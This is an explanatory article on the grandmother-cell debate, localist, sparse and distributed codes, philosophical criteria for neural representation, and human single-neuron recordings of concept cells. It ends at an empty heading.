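# Can a single neuron stand for a concept such as "cat"? Grandmother cells, sparse coding and the limits of reading single units

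## What is a grandmother cell, and where did the idea come from?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron dedicated to one familiar person, object or category, so that its activity alone identifies that thing. The name comes from the usual example, a cell that becomes active when you see your grandmother, from any angle and whatever she is wearing, and stays quiet for everyone else. A cell for "cat" would likewise respond only to cats. Neuroscientists have argued since around 1970 about whether brains contain such cells. Researchers working on artificial neural networks later took up the argument, notably after a network built in 2012 turned out to contain a much-publicised "cat neuron".

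The rival view is that the brain represents a thing by a pattern of activity across many cells, none of which is specific to that thing. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) uses a grandmother as an example. One cell might respond to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and only their combined activity identifies one particular person.

### Neurons, units and layers

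A neuron communicates by sending brief electrical impulses to the neurons it connects to. The impulses are all much alike, but how often they come varies. The number per second is the neuron's firing rate. Experimenters measure it by placing a very fine electrode beside the cell and counting impulses while an animal or a patient looks at pictures. If a neuron fires twice a second most of the time and forty times a second when a face appears, they say it responds to faces.

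An artificial network consists of units, which are loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit outputs a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming activation by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the simplest version, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) uses for some of its examples, the activation is 1 if the sum exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Most later networks use graded activations but still compute the weighted sum.

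A toy problem from the same chapter, slightly trimmed here, shows why such networks need layers. Take the strings *wig*, *leg*, *weg* and *lig*. *Wig* and *leg* are English words, *weg* and *lig* are not. Suppose that each letter has a unit, and that these units connect directly to a "word" unit with threshold θ. Write w, l, i and e for the strengths of the connections from the four letters that vary (*g* is always present, so it can be left out of the sum). The word unit has to satisfy four conditions:

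- for *wig*, w + i > θ
- for *leg*, l + e > θ
- for *weg*, w + e ≤ θ
- for *lig*, l + i ≤ θ

Adding the conditions for *wig* and *leg* gives w + l + i + e > 2θ, but adding those for *weg* and *lig* gives w + l + i + e ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of strengths works. Whether a string is a word depends on which letters occur together, and separate letters carry no information about that.

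A layer in between solves this, with one unit for the pair *wi* and one for the pair *le*. If each letter connects to its pair unit with strength 1 and the pair unit has a threshold of 1.5, it becomes active only when both letters are present. The word unit then needs just one active pair unit.

Repeating this process over several layers produces units that respond to quite complicated things, though each unit only adds and compares. The visual system seemed to work in a similar way. In the 1950s and 1960s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a line at a particular angle, and cells further along the pathway that respond to more elaborate patterns. According to Gross, cells along this pathway became more selective about the pattern and less sensitive to where on the retina it fell. If that trend continued far enough, it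 would lead to a cell for a whole object. Hubel and Wiesel did not commit themselves to this, and wrote in 1965 that how far such analysis could go was "anyone's guess".

### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

Hinton and colleagues gave the definitions that most of the later debate relies on. In a local (or localist) representation, each entity has its own computing element, or unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. In a sparse code, each entity activates only a small fraction of the units. The table shows how four units could code four animals under each scheme, where 0 means silent, 1 weakly active and 2 strongly active.

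| Animal | Localist | Sparse | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 | 2 2 1 1 |
| Dog | 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 | 2 1 2 1 |
| Horse | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 | 1 2 1 2 |
| Cow | 0 0 0 2 | 2 0 0 2 | 1 1 2 2 |

Under the localist code, activity in the first unit is enough to identify a cat. Under the sparse code, that unit is active for cats and cows, and its neighbour is active for cats and dogs, so both must be active to identify a cat. In Hinton and colleagues' description, each unit stands for a set of items, and the item present is the one that belongs to every active unit's set. Under the distributed code, every unit is active for every animal, so knowing that a unit is active doesn't help identify the animal, and even its exact level of activity leaves two animals possible.

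Two active units out of four is hardly sparse, but the table has too few units to show anything sparser. People who speak of sparse codes in the brain have in mind something like a few active cells in a hundred or a thousand. A code can be both sparse and distributed. The sparse column counts as distributed by the 1986 definition because each unit serves two animals, even though the number of active units is kept low. Sharing units also lets a code represent more animals, since four units can stand for four animals if each works alone and six if they work in pairs.

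A code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities, as Plaut and McClelland (2010) pointed out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. Their example is a model of reading with three layers, for the strokes that make up letters, for letters in each position, and for words. The letter layer is localist relative to letters, because it has one unit for each letter in each position, but distributed relative to words, because *time* activates four units and the unit for an initial *t* is also active for *tone* and *tape*. Page, a defender of localist models, complained that psychologists habitually overlooked this. They would present a network as thoroughly distributed because it had no units for words, even though its input units coded single speech sounds locally.

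Whether a unit is localist depends on which concept we are asking about. A unit that is localist for whiskers could be one part of a distributed code for cats.

### Konorski, Gross and Lettvin

The idea of one cell above all the others predates any recording from a single neuron. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined that consciousness is attached to a "pontifical" cell, which all the others influence. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells.

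Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, made the first detailed scientific proposal in 1967. He extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy upwards to what he called gnostic units, single neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions, animate objects and places. He expected cells of one kind to lie together in "gnostic fields", so that damage to one field would take away the recognition of one class of things. The proposal also drew on evidence from brain damage. Konorski had treated head wounds in the war and knew patients who had lost the ability to recognise particular kinds of object. Unlike most vision researchers at the time, he also knew that damage to the inferior temporal cortex, low on the side of the brain, impairs visual discrimination in monkeys.

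In 1969 and 1972, Gross and colleagues at MIT reported neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. Konorski took them as confirmation, and for years they were the best evidence that anything like a grandmother cell existed. Gross was more careful. Even the most selective face cells usually fire to a variety of faces, if more weakly, and the responses of many vary with different aspects of a face, as expected of cells in an ensemble. There were also far more cells for faces than for fruit or branches. Gross's explanation was that monkeys have to tell individual faces apart, even though faces are very alike, and have no comparable need to tell one banana from another.

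The name "grandmother cell" came from a joke that Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students around 1969. (The abstract of Gross's article dates the story to 1967, but its patient comes from Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, published in 1969.) In the story, a brilliant but unknown neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch has located some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", seen from the front or upside down, in a photograph or a caricature. He removes all of these cells from Portnoy, a man obsessed with his mother. In the recovery room, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them. He can still conceive of mothers in general, but not of his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

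The surgery depends on a localist code. Hinton and colleagues tested a distributed code by training a small network to link 20 letter strings to 20 arbitrary "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 shared units, until it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit usually made several words slightly less reliable instead of deleting one. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

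Lettvin's story is also ambiguous. The cells respond to *a* mother, but Portnoy loses *his* mother. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) notes that later writers often conflated the two readings, a cell for one individual and a cell for everything of a kind. Some still object to this. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers described grandmother cells as coding for "familiar categories", Max Coltheart replied that your grandmother is not a category, and that a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell. By Coltheart's definition, a cat cell would qualify only if it coded for one particular cat, but most writers use the term more loosely.

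### Barlow's cardinals

Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist who had found "bug detector" cells in the frog's retina, offered the serious alternative of the time. His 1972 article set out five "dogmas", which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. He proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. In his account, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern about as complex as the events a word stands for. He also proposed that a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the pattern is present.

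Barlow argued against grandmother cells, though his proposal sounds close to a neuron for "cat". He thought one cell could not capture the many dimensions of what we see, so he proposed several cells for each object. He called them cardinal cells because cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank lower. In *Horace Barlow*, Sejnowski (2021) explains that each cardinal cell represents some combination of an object's features, and a population of these cells represents the object. The 1972 abstract doesn't say how many cells "small" means.

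David Marr, who worked on the theory of vision, objected that even a complete description of what the cells do would leave out what the system is computing. Sejnowski suspected that the theories of the period were about single neurons because experimenters could record from only one neuron at a time.

### Straw man and revival

The term "grandmother cell" spread faster than any definition of it. Barlow criticised grandmother cells in 1972 without explaining the term. By 2002 Gross found it in nearly every introductory textbook, often as a straw man used to show the merits of ensemble coding. The version that is easiest to refute has a single cell for each thing, and Lettvin's story has changed to match it. The surgeon in his original story deletes thousands of cells, but in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) the surgeon deletes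 only one. Barwich suggests that the idea also lasted because nobody had a better one. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such a cell existed, but admitted that "we have no good alternative to offer".

Opinion began to shift in the 2000s, after recordings from patients revealed concept cells, neurons that respond to one person or object across different pictures and even to the written name. In 2009 Bowers argued that grandmother cells were biologically plausible. Plaut and McClelland replied that they were not. Roy went further than Bowers in *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), arguing that the brain uses grandmother cells widely.

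Bowers's later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, restated the hypothesis so that critics would stop attacking the wrong one. The hypothesis covers only familiar things, so it doesn't require a neuron for every face on earth. A grandmother cell may also respond weakly to similar things, but it identifies its own category by firing above some threshold. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* (2019) argues that the main evidence against such cells comes from studies that looked for selective responses to unfamiliar stimuli, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

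Bowers seems right that the textbook version is not what Konorski or Lettvin described. Their version is better but harder to test, because it allows that a dedicated cell may respond a little to other things, which makes its activity look much like that of a shared cell. Plaut and McClelland make this point with the reading model, where the input *blur* also partly activates the unit for *blue*, even though each word has its own unit.

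### One cell, a dedicated set, or a shared set

At least three claims go by the name of grandmother cells, and evidence against one of them often gets used against another.

The most extreme version of the idea is that each concept has exactly one cell. None of the people above defended it as a theory of the brain. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, one of the discoverers of concept cells, told Quanta Magazine that if it were true, the chance of coming across the right cell would be close to zero. It would also mean that the death of one neuron could wipe out a concept.

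A more serious claim is that each concept has its own set of interchangeable cells, which represent nothing else. Gross's definition allows for this, and Lettvin's 18,000 mother cells are an example. In the table, this is the localist column with many copies of each unit. Losing a few copies would do no harm, but losing all of them would remove that concept and leave the rest intact, as happened to Portnoy.

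Alternatively, each concept activates a small set of cells that also take part in other concepts, as in the sparse column. Barlow's cardinal cells come closest to this. The firing of a cell that responds to cats would then be good evidence of a cat but not proof, since something else can also make it fire. Destroying the whole set would damage several concepts at once. If an experimenter finds a cell that fires for cats and for none of the other pictures shown, they can't tell whether it belongs to a dedicated set or a shared one, because the pictures may not have included the other thing it responds to.

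## What would have to be true for a unit to represent "cat"?

Suppose someone finds a unit, in a brain or an artificial network, that is active for every cat picture in a test set and silent for every other picture. Neuroscientists often say that a unit like this represents "cat", but they don't agree on what would justify saying so. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery ran survey experiments in which they showed researchers invented findings. In one version a brain area responded only to faces, in another it responded to faces and houses, and a further experiment added evidence that the rest of the brain used the response. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, cite the study as showing that neuroscientists are highly uncertain about which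 findings count as evidence for representation.

The word "represent" has weak and strong uses, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three levels. At the weakest, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the next, the information must also matter to the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could use. At the strongest, later stages must actually use it. The paper doesn't choose between the levels, because different research projects need different ones. But the weakest is too weak for the claim that one unit stands for a concept, since at that level your heart rate represents how excited you are.

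### Information and invariance

The unit must at least carry information about cats, and Pohl and colleagues give formulas for this. Let s be the feature of interest (cat or not), r the unit's response, and n some other feature, such as the lighting. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s, which is one bit if cats and non-cats are equally common. A vertical bar means "given", so H(s|r) is the uncertainty about s that remains once we know the response. The mutual information I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) is the uncertainty that the response removes. Then:

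- sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)
- specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)
- invariance to n = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is high if we can infer the presence of a cat from the response, and specificity is high if few other things make the response vary. (Doctors use the same two words for different properties of a test.)

Suppose we have 200 pictures of cats and 200 of dogs, half of each in dim light and half in bright light. The unit's activation is 0 for every dog, 1 for a cat in dim light and 2 for a cat in bright light. We can always tell from the response whether the picture shows a cat, so I(s;r) is one bit and sensitivity is 1. The response has an entropy of 1.5 bits, because half the pictures give 0 and a quarter each give 1 and 2, so specificity is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An average of half a bit of uncertainty about the response remains once we know whether the picture shows a cat. The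 lighting accounts for all of it, so invariance to lighting is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.

A unit can score zero for invariance and still separate every cat from every dog. A later unit with a threshold of 0.5 would recover the category perfectly. For a unit to represent "cat", it seems that the variation in its response must do no harm, and whether it does depends on how later stages read the unit. Still, later stages have less processing to do if the response stays the same across angles and lighting. Baker, Lange and colleagues make this point about a state with the content "there is a cat", which is more usable if it is the same whether the cat is seen, felt or heard.

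High sensitivity can also be an accident of the test pictures. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter looking for a neural response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. Using apples that can be green when ripe would let the experimenter vary the two separately.

The same could happen if all the cats in the test set were lying on sofas and none of the dogs were. A unit that detects sofas would then have a sensitivity of 1. Conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), where n now records whether there is a sofa, should reveal the problem. But in this set the sofa already determines the category, so H(s|n) is zero and the measure is 0/0. No analysis of these pictures can tell a cat unit from a sofa unit, so the experimenter has to add pictures of dogs on sofas and cats on lawns.

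For artificial networks, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions on representation, Information, Use and Misrepresentation, into tests based on probes. The information test works because a probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) can't fall below the uncertainty about the property that remains given the activations. If Z is the property and h the activations, the mutual information I(Z;h) is at least the entropy H(Z) minus that loss, so a loss below H(Z) guarantees that the activations carry information about the property.

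But information about cats is nearly everywhere in the visual system. Even the retina's output contains what the brain needs to recognise one, though only elaborate further processing can extract it. Later stages can lose this information but never add to it, a result known as the data processing inequality. They can, however, put it in a more convenient format. Many researchers therefore allow only linear probes, which take a weighted sum much as a unit does. The format is about as convenient as it can be if a threshold on one unit's output is enough to tell cats from everything else.

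Even then, we can't tell what a unit's activity means from how much information it carries about cats. A unit active for everything except cats carries exactly as much as one active only for cats.

### Exclusive to cats

A unit for "cat" should also be inactive for everything else. If it is active for both cats and cars, then in Pohl and colleagues' terms it is specific only to the combination. Since no set of test pictures covers everything, Plaut and McClelland conclude that researchers can only estimate how sparsely a neuron responds.

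"Exclusive" can also mean that no other part of the system does the same job. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, require this of a representation. They argue that if either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, neither group can be *the* representation behind it. By this standard, only the whole set of 18,000 mother cells in Lettvin's story would represent Portnoy's mother, and no single cell would, because the others do the same job. The requirement looks too strict for the present question, since a spare copy of a cat unit is presumably still a cat unit. It also isn't one of the three aspects mentioned in the title of the published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022). Penn Today's *defining neural representation* lists those as correlation, causal role and purpose.

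### Used by later stages

Some activity in a brain area may merely spill over from its neighbours. Such activity could be perfectly correlated with cats and still have no effect on how the animal responds to them. To show that a response matters, an experimenter has to interfere with it. In the classic case, which Pohl and colleagues cite, Salzman and colleagues (1990) stimulated neurons in the monkey brain that respond to movement in a particular direction. The monkeys' reports of which way things were moving shifted towards that direction.

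In Harding's version for networks, an intervention must reduce the information that the activations carry about the property while leaving information about other properties roughly unchanged. The reduction must hold for every probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read that information. If the network does worse at its task after such an intervention, it was using the information.

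The second part matters because the same activations can carry several kinds of information at once. Harding imagines giving the language model BERT the sentence "The man with the children … at us" to complete. BERT rates "waves" as more likely than "wave", but the difference disappears when an experimenter erases the information about which nouns are singular. That could be because BERT was using this information, but it could equally be because the intervention also scrambled the model's analysis of the sentence structure. In the same way, switching off a cat unit might make a network worse at recognising cats only because the unit also helped it detect fur in general.

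The system also has to use the unit in a way that fits what the unit represents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which isn't serving as a map if it can only soak up spilled milk. Yetman requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and that the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't upset it. A unit that raised the activity of the whole next layer whenever a cat appeared would meet this standard only if some of its effects had to do with cats.

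### Firing at a fox

If the unit becomes active for a small fox at dusk and the network answers "cat", most people would say the unit's response was wrong. That judgement makes sense only if what activates the unit can differ from what *should* activate it. Random activity wouldn't count as error, because a unit that carries no information about cats doesn't represent them, correctly or incorrectly.

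Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. BERT is again the example. It might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing other information, and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. For the fox, the experimenter would set the cat unit to its usual value for non-cats. If the network then outputs "fox", the unit's activity was responsible for the mistake.

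Yetman doesn't accept that representations must be capable of error in this way. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, as does the philosopher Nicholas Shea in the 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Yetman replies that the same map can produce either. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and someone who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. These examples show that behaviour can fail without an error in the representation and succeed despite one. But they don't show how to do without a standard of correctness, because we still call the first map accurate and the second inaccurate.

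Harding's test gets its standard from the task. The output "improves" only if somebody has already decided that "fox" is the better answer.

### The disjunction problem

If a unit represents whatever activates it, and both cats and small foxes in poor light activate it, then it represents "cat or small fox in poor light", and responding to a fox is not a mistake. Any other apparent error can be removed the same way, by adding another "or". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Baker, Lange and colleagues illustrate it with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. If an electrical outlet that looks like a face also activated it, then judged by information alone, the region would correctly represent "face or face-like object".

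A unit that never responds to a fox might still represent pointed ears and a certain texture of fur instead of cats, since everything that activates it has those features. Further experiments can help here, because a hairless cat or a rabbit in a cat costume separates the animal from its usual features, much as a ripe green apple separates ripeness from colour. But more pictures cannot decide whether a response to a fox is an error, because they only add to the list of things that activate the unit.

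Baker, Lansdell and Kording give a case where the feature that correlates best with neurons' activity is not what they represent. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows quickly in their field of view. The neurons involved may correlate more closely with looming shapes than with danger, since many looming shapes are harmless. But only danger gives the animal a reason to flee. Missing a predator is far worse than running from a shadow, so a useful danger signal will produce many false alarms.

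They solve this by appealing to purpose, or teleology. A heart circulates blood and also makes a rhythmic sound, but only circulating blood is its function. On backward-looking accounts, this is because hearts exist now as a result of past hearts circulating blood. On forward-looking accounts, it is because circulation contributes to something the body is organised to achieve. Shea's theory, as Harding summarises it, is also teleological. Under this theory, a component represents a property if the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

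Trained networks seem well suited to this approach, because we know what they were trained for. If the training set contained foxes labelled "fox", training penalised the answer "cat" for a fox, so activity for the fox at dusk is an error. But if the training set contained no foxes, the training history doesn't settle whether the unit represents "cat" or "cat or fox", because both descriptions fit the animal present whenever the unit's activity helped. A network trained only to reconstruct its input pictures raises a further problem, because nothing in its training concerned cats as such. Harding adds that modern language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it isn't obvious which objective sets the standard.

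A forward-looking account makes what a unit represents depend on the task the network is used for. Suppose the same network is used in a cat flap to keep foxes out and in a wildlife camera to count small furry predators. If the unit responds to a fox at dusk, that is an error in the cat flap but a correct detection in the camera. Baker, Lange and colleagues accept this kind of pluralism about usable information, and concede that such information alone doesn't settle which task is the right one to consider. An animal at least has its own goals, but that may not settle what its neurons represent. Frogs strike at cardboard cut-outs that share only the general shape and movement of a worm, and after decades researchers still debate what the frog's prey-detecting neurons represent.

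The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a solution that doesn't rely on purposes, called asymmetric dependence. On this account, a unit that responds to both cats and foxes represents cats if foxes activate it only because cats do. If cats stopped activating it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, cats would still activate it. One could test this in an artificial network by changing the connections. But a unit that adds up evidence from ears and fur may not show the asymmetry. A change that stops it responding to foxes could well stop it responding to cats, which would suggest that it represents ears and fur.

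*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) finds both causal and teleological accounts unsatisfactory. Its example of error is a piece of rope that triggers the representation of a snake. It looks for the distinguishing feature of true representation in how a mental state can become separated from its cause.

Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents if they go together so closely in the training data that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the other. This seems right for a unit in a network if every cat in its training data had pointed ears and fur. With more varied training data and a definite task, "cat" becomes a better answer than its rivals, but that answer depends on the training and the task, so recording from the unit alone won't provide it.

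### "Responds to" and "codes for"

Bowers's dispute with Plaut and McClelland is also about the difference between what makes a unit active and what its activity means. In 2009 Bowers argued that a neuron may respond to several people or objects and still be a grandmother cell, as long as it *codes for* only one of them. In a passage Roy quotes, Bowers's key claim is that a localist unit codes for one familiar thing and doesn't directly contribute to representing anything else.

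Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers never defined "codes for". Their best interpretation was that he meant knowledge, which a network stores in the strengths of its connections. In their model of reading, the knowledge that *time* is a word lies entirely in the connections between one word unit and its letters. Without that unit, the model can no longer recognize *time* as a word, regardless of which other units were active when the word appeared. But most researchers use "representation" to mean patterns of activity, which can be distributed even when the knowledge is local. Plaut and McClelland argued that if the claim is about knowledge, the recordings Bowers relied on are weak evidence for it because they measure only activity.

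That last point seems correct, but the distinction is still worth keeping, and the condition about use makes it testable. A unit codes only for cats if later stages use its activity as evidence of a cat and of nothing else. If a cat unit responds to a fox too weakly to affect later stages, it doesn't code for foxes. In the sparse code in the earlier table, by contrast, the unit shared by cats and cows codes for both, because its activity counts towards either answer. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to know how the unit's activity affects later stages.

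### The tulip and the piece of toast

Plaut and McClelland had a deeper objection, to the idea that there is a list of "one things" for neurons to code. They began with McClelland's maternal grandmother, Ethyl Watts Shaffer, who was plainly one person. Then they listed things that are just as individual: Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, one of the tulips in a vase on McClelland's dining table, and the piece of toast that Bowers (they imagined) ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. Does anyone have neurons dedicated to each of these?

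Bowers met that piece of toast only once, so he must have recognised it from experience with other pieces. The localist therefore needs units for classes, such as toast in general. But toast varies with the bread, the slicing, the browning and whether it has Marmite on it, and any of these differences may matter on some occasion. Wherever the localist stops adding units for subclasses, some things that a person sometimes needs to tell apart will share a unit. The localist could instead give every piece of toast its own unit and let all of them contribute to recognising the next one, but then the knowledge is spread over many units and the theory is no longer localist. They argued that a distributed code avoids the problem because similar things get overlapping patterns, and experience can adjust the overlap.

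Bowers replied in 2010 that the theory requires a unit only for a class of familiar things that the person can identify. McClelland needs a unit for a given tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a unit for tulips in general may be enough. The vividness of each tulip might come from the particular set of neurons active at all levels of the visual system.

The slice of toast therefore needs no neuron, because nobody can pick it out from others like it. Experimenters could also apply this criterion before recording anything, by finding out what the person can identify.

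It is less successful against the argument about subclasses. People can identify a cat, a Siamese, a wet cat, a frightened cat and their own cat, and they can learn new distinctions in an afternoon. Bowers could accept a unit for each of these, but then one animal will activate many units, and much of what the person knows about it will be represented by which units are active together. Or Bowers could stop at "cat" and leave the finer differences to the other active neurons, as in the reply about vividness. The cat unit would then signal only that there is a cat, and later stages would need the pattern of activity for anything more. Either way, there could still be a unit for "cat", but it would explain less than the phrase "grandmother cell" suggests.

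### Is a cat cell a grandmother cell?

Coltheart would not count a unit for cats in general as a grandmother cell, because a grandmother is an individual, not a category. Bowers answered that selective neurons exist at different levels of description. The hand cells that Gross and colleagues found may work at a basic level of categorization, and the neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston may work at a finer one. Roy goes further and counts a cell for animals or houses as evidence for grandmother cells, because he considers abstraction their essential feature and such a cell abstracts from differences in shape and size.

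Bowers and Roy have a point, because to the brain an individual is also a kind of class. You encounter your grandmother thousands of times, in different clothes and at different ages, and a cell for her has to respond the same way each time. Plaut and McClelland frame their own question in these terms, asking which experiences should count as experiences of the same thing.

But the two cases group encounters on different grounds, so they have different standards for error. A cell for your grandmother would be wrong if it fired at a stranger who looked exactly like her. A unit for "cat" has to respond to unfamiliar cats, since most of the cats it is exposed to will be new. A neuron that responds to one actress in every photograph therefore shows that a cell can be invariant across views of one person. Testing whether any cell is invariant across different cats requires pictures of unfamiliar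 cats.

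## What do recordings from single neurons in brains show?

The neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston belonged to a patient with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control someone's seizures, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find this tissue, they insert thin electrodes deep into the brain and leave them there for seven to ten days while the patient stays in hospital. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used electrodes that ended in nine fine wires, eight that could pick up the impulses of individual cells and one that served as a reference.

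Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala and is central to remembering events. Neighbouring cells there usually respond to unrelated things. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) explain in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that brain scanners and scalp electrodes miss these responses because they measure many cells at once.

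Even a fine wire often picks up impulses from several cells. Software sorts the impulses by shape, because one cell's impulses look much the same each time at a given wire. Researchers call a group of impulses a single unit if it seems to come from one cell, and a multi-unit if it seems to come from a few. (These are different from the units of an artificial network.) Published counts often include both kinds. A multi-unit that responds to two people might be two neurons that respond to one person each.

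The method has serious limits. Doctors place the electrodes where they suspect that seizures start, so some of the recorded cells may be diseased. A session in the 2005 study yielded 47 units on average and lasted about half an hour, which is enough time to show about a hundred pictures. That is a tiny sample of what a person can recognise, and a cell that stays silent for all of them may respond strongly to something the experimenter didn't think of. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2015), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, add that many of these cells hardly fire without the right picture, so even detecting them takes careful sorting.

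### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

The 2005 study had eight patients. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers picked after interviewing the patient. The researchers quickly checked which pictures had produced a response in at least one unit, and later showed three to eight versions of each, mixed with other pictures. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it contained a human face.

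A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of impulses over the six showings was at least two and exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. These 132 units responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures.

The Aniston unit, in the left hippocampus, responded to all seven photographs of Aniston alone and to none of the other 80 pictures, not even those of her with Brad Pitt. It fired about five times between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of the seven photographs appeared, and rarely fired the rest of the time.

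Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured invariance by treating a unit's response as a test for one person, such as Jennifer Aniston. The test says "Aniston" whenever the response exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the Aniston pictures but also lets in more pictures of other things. Plotting the fraction of Aniston pictures caught against the fraction of other pictures let in, across all thresholds, gives a curve. The area under it is the probability that a random picture of Aniston produces a larger response than a random picture of something else, counting a tie as half. The area for the Aniston unit was 1.00, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

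The researchers then repeated the calculation for 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures, and called a unit invariant only if the real set gave a larger area than all 99. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed, with a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals (spiders, seals and horses) and two to kinds of food. The animal units come closest to a unit for "cat", but five is a small sample.

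Another unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. It didn't respond to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. A face and a written name share no useful visual feature, so the unit seems to have responded to the person they stood for. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person or object and its name, though the researchers tested names in just 18 of their 21 sessions.

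In a third case, a multi-unit responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera", but also to pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. If the multi-unit represented the opera house, its response to the temple was an error that matched the patient's. But the patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike, so a unit that responded to their shape would also have responded to both. The response to the written words is the only evidence against that explanation.

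The researchers did not think they had found neurons that code for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things, although six of those were multi-units. The researchers had tried very few pictures, yet within half an hour they found some that triggered a response, which suggested to them that each cell might represent several things. Estimates of how many things a cell represents rest on the same reasoning.

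### Spoken names and co-stars

A follow-up by Quian Quiroga and others in 2009 added recorded speech. Roy quotes the results for a neuron in the hippocampus that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the test.

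Some of these cells also responded to people connected to the first person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to photographs and the written name of Mr. T. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, though all three acted in the *Rocky* films. A third responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*. A cell for the cast of *Friends* should respond to the whole cast, so Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that the cells follow the patient's own associations and not general categories.

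Such cells are a problem for the idea that each concept has its own dedicated neurons. A defender could reply that the picture of Kudrow reminds the patient of Aniston, so the neuron still codes only for Aniston, in Bowers's sense, even though it responds to both. But being reminded takes time, so if this explanation is right, the neuron should respond later to Kudrow than to Aniston.

Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried looked at this timing in 2015. They had patients learn to associate a picture that a neuron responded to with one that it didn't. Some neurons soon began to respond to both. In about half of these cases, the researchers found no difference in timing between the new response and the old one. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this to mean that the neuron's own tuning had changed. That seems the better explanation for those neurons, although failing to find a delay doesn't prove that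 there was none. In the other half, the second picture may have reminded the patient of the first.

### One person in two stories

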